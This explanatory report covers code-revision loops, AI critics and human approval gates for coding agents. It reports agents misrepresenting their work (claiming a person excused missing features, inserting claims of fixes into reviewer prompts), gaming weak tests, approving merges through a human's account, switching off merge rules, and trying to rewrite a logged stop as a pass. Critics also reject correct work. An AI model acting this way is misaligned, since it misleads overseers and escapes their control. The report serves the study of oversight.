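Without such checks, code can get steadily worse. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten pieces of secure code and asked it to improve each one ten times in a row. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had increased by 37.6%. The average number of vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in the last three. In one case, GPT-4o sped up a memory function by removing the check that kept the function within its allotted memory, and later rounds added more faults.

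The number of vulnerabilities varied widely with the type of request. Requests for new features led to 158, requests for speed to 124, requests to make the code better to 67, and requests for better security to 38. Even the security requests did harm, for example when GPT-4o replaced a standard encryption routine with one of its own. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) also found that security declined in 28.6% of GPT-4o's revision sequences even when the instructions asked for stronger security, and the damage included deleted validation code.

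These experiments show the risk of revising code when nobody has reported a specific fault. Shukla and colleagues began with code in which neither analysis tools nor experts had found a vulnerability, so its security could only stay the same or get worse. Nobody tested or corrected the code between rounds. The results don't show what happens when a critic identifies a real gap and then checks the repair.

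Specific criticism seems to work better. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), models wrote login systems, then audited and revised them against guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. This was the most effective strategy tested and fixed weaknesses that remained after a single detailed prompt, but only stronger models did it reliably. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also found that revision improved security overall but could add new weaknesses.

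### Correct work that revision spoils

Revision can raise a model's overall accuracy while making many of its correct answers wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) counted how often models corrected wrong answers and how often they spoiled right ones. On school mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.5 percentage points. The model corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44, or 19.1% of those it had originally got right. On yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations of model and method.

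Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision then changes accuracy by:

> (1 − a)·r − a·h

Llama's counts imply that about 17% of its first answers were right, and that revision corrected about 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 19% of the right ones. Revision helped because there were few right answers to spoil. At the same rates, it would lower accuracy if more than about 65% of the first answers were right. If these rates applied to the health-app plan, which meets eight of its twelve requirements, revision would on average fix 1.4 of the unmet requirements but break 1.5 of those already met. A strong planner's rates are probably much better than this small model's, but the better the first draft, the more important it is that revisions leave correct parts alone.

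False criticism can make revision more damaging. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested how coding agents respond when a user complains about correct code. Depending on the model, the agents edited the code after 56% to 80% of these complaints, and some of the edits broke it. An agent can do this harm without saying that it agrees with the complaint.

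Telling an agent to stand firm was a poor remedy. Under such rules, one model, 3.5 Flash, left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. A better method had the agent record, before replying, which claims it had tested. When a complaint contradicted a test, the agent could then ask the user for a concrete failing example. With this method, unnecessary edits fell to between 23% and 50%, and another model, 3.8 Flash, completed 70% of its tasks instead of 55%. The 3.5 Flash model also tried to fix the code after all 11 valid reports, though this is a small sample.

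The same method would work for a planner. If a critic reported that the doctor could open a result without a code, the planner should be able to point to the step that requires one and ask the critic for a case where that step fails. A planner that cannot reject a finding will have to change the plan even when it is right.

A critic can also correct its own false finding later. One auditor reported that the new grep should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual says a negative number means no limit. The coding agent made the change. The next auditor reread the manual, reported the change as a fault, and had it reversed. This worked because the auditor could consult the original requirement and checked the whole program rather than just the latest repair.

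### Changes that satisfy only the critic

A planner can also clear a finding without making the requested change, as with the health-app sentence that contained only a promise to follow a retention policy.

Shafique and colleagues found a similar case in their version of `less`. The program accepted eleven command-line options and stored the user's choices but never used them. These options remained after four rounds of audit, and the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect. The design had identified the scrolling mechanism that several options needed, but the agents never built it. The agents also sometimes claimed that a person had excused them from building a feature when nobody had.

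It isn't clear whether the agents wrote these options to get past the tests or left them unfinished, but the reviewer faces the same problem either way. Shafique and colleagues suggest reviewing the tests separately, to distinguish those that check a feature's effect from those that check only that it exists. For the health app, a weak test would check that the patient can switch off sharing, while a strong one would check that the copy is gone from storage afterwards.

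Repeated requests for improvement can also make agents add unnecessary material. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that coding agents kept editing sound code when asked to improve it again. The code grew, and agents removed things they had added a few turns earlier or restored things they had deleted. GPT-5.4 reversed up to 13 of its own additions per project. In a plan, such extra text would give the approver more to read and could make the plan look more thorough.

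### A critic that never accepts

Some critics reject nearly everything, including correct work. In the study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans for Mystery Blocksworld. Its overall accuracy of 79.6% on the Mystery Blocksworld plans hid this problem. Most of those plans were wrong, so rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%.

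Such extreme rates may be rare in current models, but the strictest models in the code-review test described earlier still rejected about half of the correct programs. Even at that rate, a critic reviewing plans would make the planner revise half of its good ones unnecessarily, which could make them worse.

A critic may reject good work for failing a requirement that the critic invented. When Chen and colleagues had models write tests for programs, the tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, because they demanded things that the program descriptions never mentioned. The researchers then ran each set of tests on a program they knew to be correct and discarded every set that rejected it. The false rejection rate fell from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. Replacing the wrong expected results with those from a correct program then made three to ten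 times as many sets usable.

A team can run a similar test on a plan critic by giving it a plan from an earlier project that went well, after checking that the plan meets the current requirements. If the critic reports serious faults, someone should find out whether they are real before the critic reviews anything new. The team should also test the critic on a plan with known gaps, since a critic that accepts everything would pass the first test.

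### When to stop

The right number of rounds depends on the size of the work and the quality of the checks. Bohnet and colleagues saw much of the improvement in the first round, but Liu and colleagues' formal checker still added 2.5 points in the third round. The smallest Linux programs needed one or two security audits, while `make` needed fourteen, and later audits kept finding faults that earlier ones had missed. In `less`, one audit found a case where the program failed to close a file, the next found three more, and a later one found the last. A critic that finds a fault should therefore look for others of the same kind before it returns the plan.

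Agents also rarely recognise impossible tasks. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, they identified fewer than 10% of the tasks that had no solution. If two of the owner's requirements conflict, the planner may keep producing new versions indefinitely, so the limit on reviews has to be set outside the planner. Three or four reviews seems a reasonable starting point for a plan of a few pages, though nobody has tested this number on software plans.

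Some revision loops should end before they reach the round limit. If the planner restores something it removed in an earlier round, or the critic raises the same problem again after two attempts to fix it, another round is unlikely to help and a person should look at the conflict. That person should also see the earlier versions, because the latest isn't always the best. In the health-app example, the log from the first revision and the encryption from the second are both worth keeping, once the planner removes the results from the log.

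## When human approval gates catch problems and when approval becomes habit

When the revision loop ends, the plan goes to the approver. For the health app, the approver might have fifteen minutes between meetings to read the third version of the plan and a critic's report. How much they catch depends partly on how the team has set up the gate and partly on how many similar requests they have already accepted that day.

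### Design choices

A team can put an approval gate before the agent starts on a plan, before an individual action, or before a release. At a plan gate, the approver sees the whole feature and can notice that nothing deletes the stored copies. At an action gate, the approver sees one step at a time, such as the command that removes the old columns. The approver can stop a dangerous command there but is unlikely to notice a missing access log, because the agent doesn't request approval for steps it omits. At a release gate, the approver can try the finished feature and see whether an old link still opens, but problems take more work to fix by then.

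Approving a plan also works as a safeguard only if the agent does what the plan describes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In the study by He and colleagues, the agent had a correct plan for the trip to Japan but almost always produced a wrong result. Letting people correct the agent while it worked also improved results more consistently than letting them edit its plans. A team that approves plans therefore still has to check the agent's work.

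The choice of approver should depend on what could go wrong. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data freely, asking one person to approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules, rather than a model, should assign the risk level, because malicious text in a request could cause a model to rate the request as harmless. The health-app feature sends medical data outside the company, so it would be sensible for both an engineer and a privacy specialist to approve the plan.

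Approvers often get very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

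The health-app approver should see the owner's request, the answer to each closed check with its passage, the critic's findings verbatim, and any changes since the last version. AWS would add the agent's reasoning. That could help, but the reasoning may also persuade an approver who has no time to test it.

A critic can advise the approver, decide the easy cases and pass the rest to the approver, or replace the approver, as Google's critic does for plans that no person will read. When a person makes the final decision, the team also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers in time. AWS recommends blocking the work.

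### Approving one version of a plan

An approval applies to a particular version of a plan. Suppose the health-app approver accepts a plan whose access log contains only reference numbers, and the planner later edits the plan so that the log stores whole results again. If the old approval still counts, the team will build a version that nobody approved.

GitHub can cancel an approval automatically if the code is edited afterwards. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this worked at Bashi AI, a small company whose agents wrote, approved and merged much of its code. Over about three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 proposed changes, and reviewers approved 83 of the 84 again before the merge. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only edit brought in colleagues' work from the main version of the code. One engineer described approving an unchanged piece of work again as "close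 to zero effort".

So the rule adds little work, but it produces approvals that need no thought, which is how habits form. For plans, it would be reasonable to require a new decision only after a material change, meaning one that could alter the answer to a closed check or that adds, removes or reorders a step. Correcting a spelling mistake isn't material, but changing "30 days" to "300 days" is, even though it adds only one character.

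The planner shouldn't decide which changes are material. A program could save a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if the text does, and suspend the approval whenever the current text no longer matches it. The critic would then recheck the whole plan, and the approver would see only the differences. If every difference were trivial, a fixed rule or a colleague could restore the approval.

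Manji also describes a case where approvals didn't lapse. On 14 October 2026, an agent merged seven linked changes in 58 seconds into working branches that the company's rule didn't cover. For six of them, the approval was for an earlier version, and the required tests on the merged version started only after the merge. The damage was limited because the combined change needed a new approval and a passed test before it could enter the main code, and it got both.

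Conditional approvals can also let problems through. An engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the precondition being met. An approver who would accept the health-app plan once it has an access log should therefore reject it and give the missing log as the reason.

A record of approval may not show that a person made the decision. After the company began enforcing its rule, 71 of 263 merges rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which. Agents had also used the account to temporarily switch the rule off for individual merges. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting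 only people change the rule.

### A gated workflow in practice

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) audited a stricter process they had designed for Claude Code. Its six stages are a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan, a task list, the work itself and archiving. The user has to approve each document in words before the next stage begins. A reviewer agent checks the document against a fixed list of defects for that stage and reports what it finds, but doesn't fix anything. The main agent then fixes the blocking faults and passes the remaining findings to the user.

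The audit covers nine pieces of work, including software, books and the paper itself. In the projects with surviving reports, the reviewer found a blocking fault in 15 of 20 documents at the first review. Common faults were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Only 5 of the 111 reports were clean, although the reviewer's instructions described a clean report as the usual answer. Nobody checked how many of the findings were real.

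Of thirty reviews that followed a report listing no blocking faults, six found blocking faults. The documents had changed in between, so the earlier reviews may not have missed anything, but a clean report on one version is evidently a weak reason to approve the next.

Approval in words failed in one case, when the main agent asked the authors whether to keep or replace the figures in a book chapter. They replied with a vague request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to a task list they had already approved. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes the agent had edited the tasks and sent them out, and the authors later had the replacement reversed. An approval button tied to a specific version of the list would have left less room for interpretation.

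The main agent also ran most of the other controls, and it usually decided to continue. It recorded undeclared file changes in 11 of 247 checks. All 11 should have stopped the work, but the agent stopped in only four. Once, it logged a stop and then ran a script to change the entry to a pass, but the script edited the wrong line. It also added its own text to 39 of the 81 surviving prompts for the reviewer, including claims that it had fixed earlier faults.

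Abdo and Brom suggest having software run the checks and enforce the stops, but they haven't tested this. They designed the workflow, used it themselves and had Claude Code analyse the logs. Their study also has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how gates can fail than of how often they do.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

The largest test of people at action gates comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In auto mode, a language model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic published the figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.

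Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts for actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users give them more thought, but some may have rejected a plan without a gap because they preferred another approach or wanted a smaller change.

For the experiment, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands. The 137 and 110 in the table are calculated from the published totals.

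| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89.0%. Adding human review to auto mode would have caught six more commands, for a total of 943, and raised the rate to 89.6%. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where their review was most needed.

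The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can't explain all the misses, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

These results have important limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. The planted fault was a dangerous command, the kind of fault auto mode exists to block. Nobody in this study looked for gaps in a plan, which are a different kind of fault.

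Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

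Auto mode does less well on real mistakes than on obvious ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in the company's own work. When it missed one, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The check doesn't receive the agent's own messages, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision.

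### Why approval becomes a habit

Surveys suggest that knowledge and good intentions don't prevent habitual approval. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance.

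Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more careless about approvals than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible reason is that people who rely heavily on agents hear of more incidents and have more approval prompts to get through.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. A tool that treats many past approvals as a sign of trust may therefore be relying on approvals given without review. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work, but only for a specific command or resource, and it warns against approving all future actions of one type.

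The effort needed to reject a plan also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If approving the health-app plan takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, the gate favours approval regardless of what the plan says. The approver should be able to reject the plan by ticking the check that failed.

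### OpenAI's separate reviewer

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026 to solve the same problem. It makes the approval decision in a separate model call, which keeps that decision away from an agent trained to finish the task. According to Trębacz and colleagues, this also lets OpenAI test and improve the approval policy independently of the coding agent.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under the old system. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so auto-review reduced the interruptions from 720 to three.

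On artificial test cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, such as an irreversible deletion. It also refused 99.3% of a set of actions in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. OpenAI's testers still found ways to fool it, and the company doesn't describe it as a guarantee. Auto-review also doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't stop an agent from building the whole link-sharing feature there without an access log.

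### What people do with a critic's warning

People might be expected to answer carefully if an automated check leaves them only a few questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests this. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

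| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model for the easy cases, the person for the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person's own standing rules: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 60% |

The model in the middle row referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so its recall was perfect, but people then approved 142 of the 308 requests. Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, at least in a session of about eleven minutes. The standing rules did worst mainly because people set 81% of them to "ask" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

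Some of these approvals may have been sensible. More than 80% of the people in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The prompts also described each action without mentioning that it went beyond the request. A critic should probably point this out, because "The owner did not ask for stored copies" gives an approver more useful information than "The app will store copies".

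### What people do with a clean report

A critic can also mislead an approver by what it doesn't report. A developer in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in short programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews unaided, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers presented this last kind of starting review as automatically generated.

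The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's findings on average and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who started from them ended with a median of 50%, the same as those who worked unaided. The help made their reviews longer and added more minor complaints, but it saved no time, even when the supplied review was complete.

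No developer received an empty report, but an incomplete report has a similar effect on the lines it doesn't mention. The experiment was small and GPT-4 is old. A current critic would find more problems, which would raise the total found but might also make people less inclined to look for the rest.

Checking a critic's findings catches false alarms, but not faults the critic never mentioned. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of 1,202 developers said they check whether AI comments on code are valid.

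Radiologists have faced this problem for longer. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes research on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software helped people find cancers when it was accurate, but they missed more cancers when it failed. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US regulator required radiologists to read the image before seeing the software's marks and told them not to dismiss a finding because the software had missed it.

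A rule about the order of review doesn't guarantee that the software will help. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no benefit from such software and a lower rate of detected cancers. Still, Liu and Gao cite evidence that people rely less on AI advice when they decide before seeing it, and Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review last. For the health app, the approver could spend five minutes listing what a safe sharing feature needs before opening the plan and the critic's report. An approver whose list included "who looked at it?" would notice if neither document mentioned a log.

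Giving the approver more time to investigate may not help by itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment, having people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. A critic could similarly write the best case for rejecting a plan, though a persuasive case might also lead approvers to reject some good plans.

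Approvers who read the same report aren't fully independent. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread may be chance, since the trial used only one paper and the two groups were different people. Still, the engineer and the privacy specialist could easily write down their concerns before either sees the critic's report.

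### The case for fewer gates

Routine permission prompts are a poor use of people's limited attention. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and people would catch what Anthropic's testers caught. If auto mode were already running, people would have to review about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command they caught that auto mode missed. At five seconds a prompt, that would take about 244 hours.

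Too many gates can also frustrate users into turning the prompts off or approving whole categories of commands in advance. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A less strict automated check is safer than a human gate if people leave the check on but would turn the gate off.

Fewer prompts would also leave time to give reviewers better material for each decision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. This is only a correlation, and careful people may do both. Yan's results also suggest caution, since cutting the number of prompts without improving their content achieved nothing.

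### The case for people at high-stakes gates

An automated check can recognise a dangerous command, but it can't decide for the owner whether a benefit is worth a risk. The decision whether to store a second copy of somebody's blood test for speed belongs to a person with the authority to make it, who may also have to answer for it later. People can also contribute facts that the critic lacks, such as the laboratory worker's knowledge that results sometimes change after release.

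The companies that sell automated approval don't recommend it for everything. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it described the earlier version of auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. Developers seem to agree. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

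An hour of an engineer's time is also much less than the 20 hours the health-app team might need to recover from a failed database change. But that hour has to include a real test. The engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they compared a change with something outside it, such as real data. One of them ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automatic run.

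For the health app, this suggests two human gates. At the first, the engineer and the privacy specialist approve one version of the plan. The second comes just before the agent removes the old columns from the live database, when the engineer restores them on a copy of the database and opens the previous version of the app. Automated checks can handle the routine commands in between. The team could also keep the old columns until every patient has the new version, which would make a mistake at the first gate much easier to undo.
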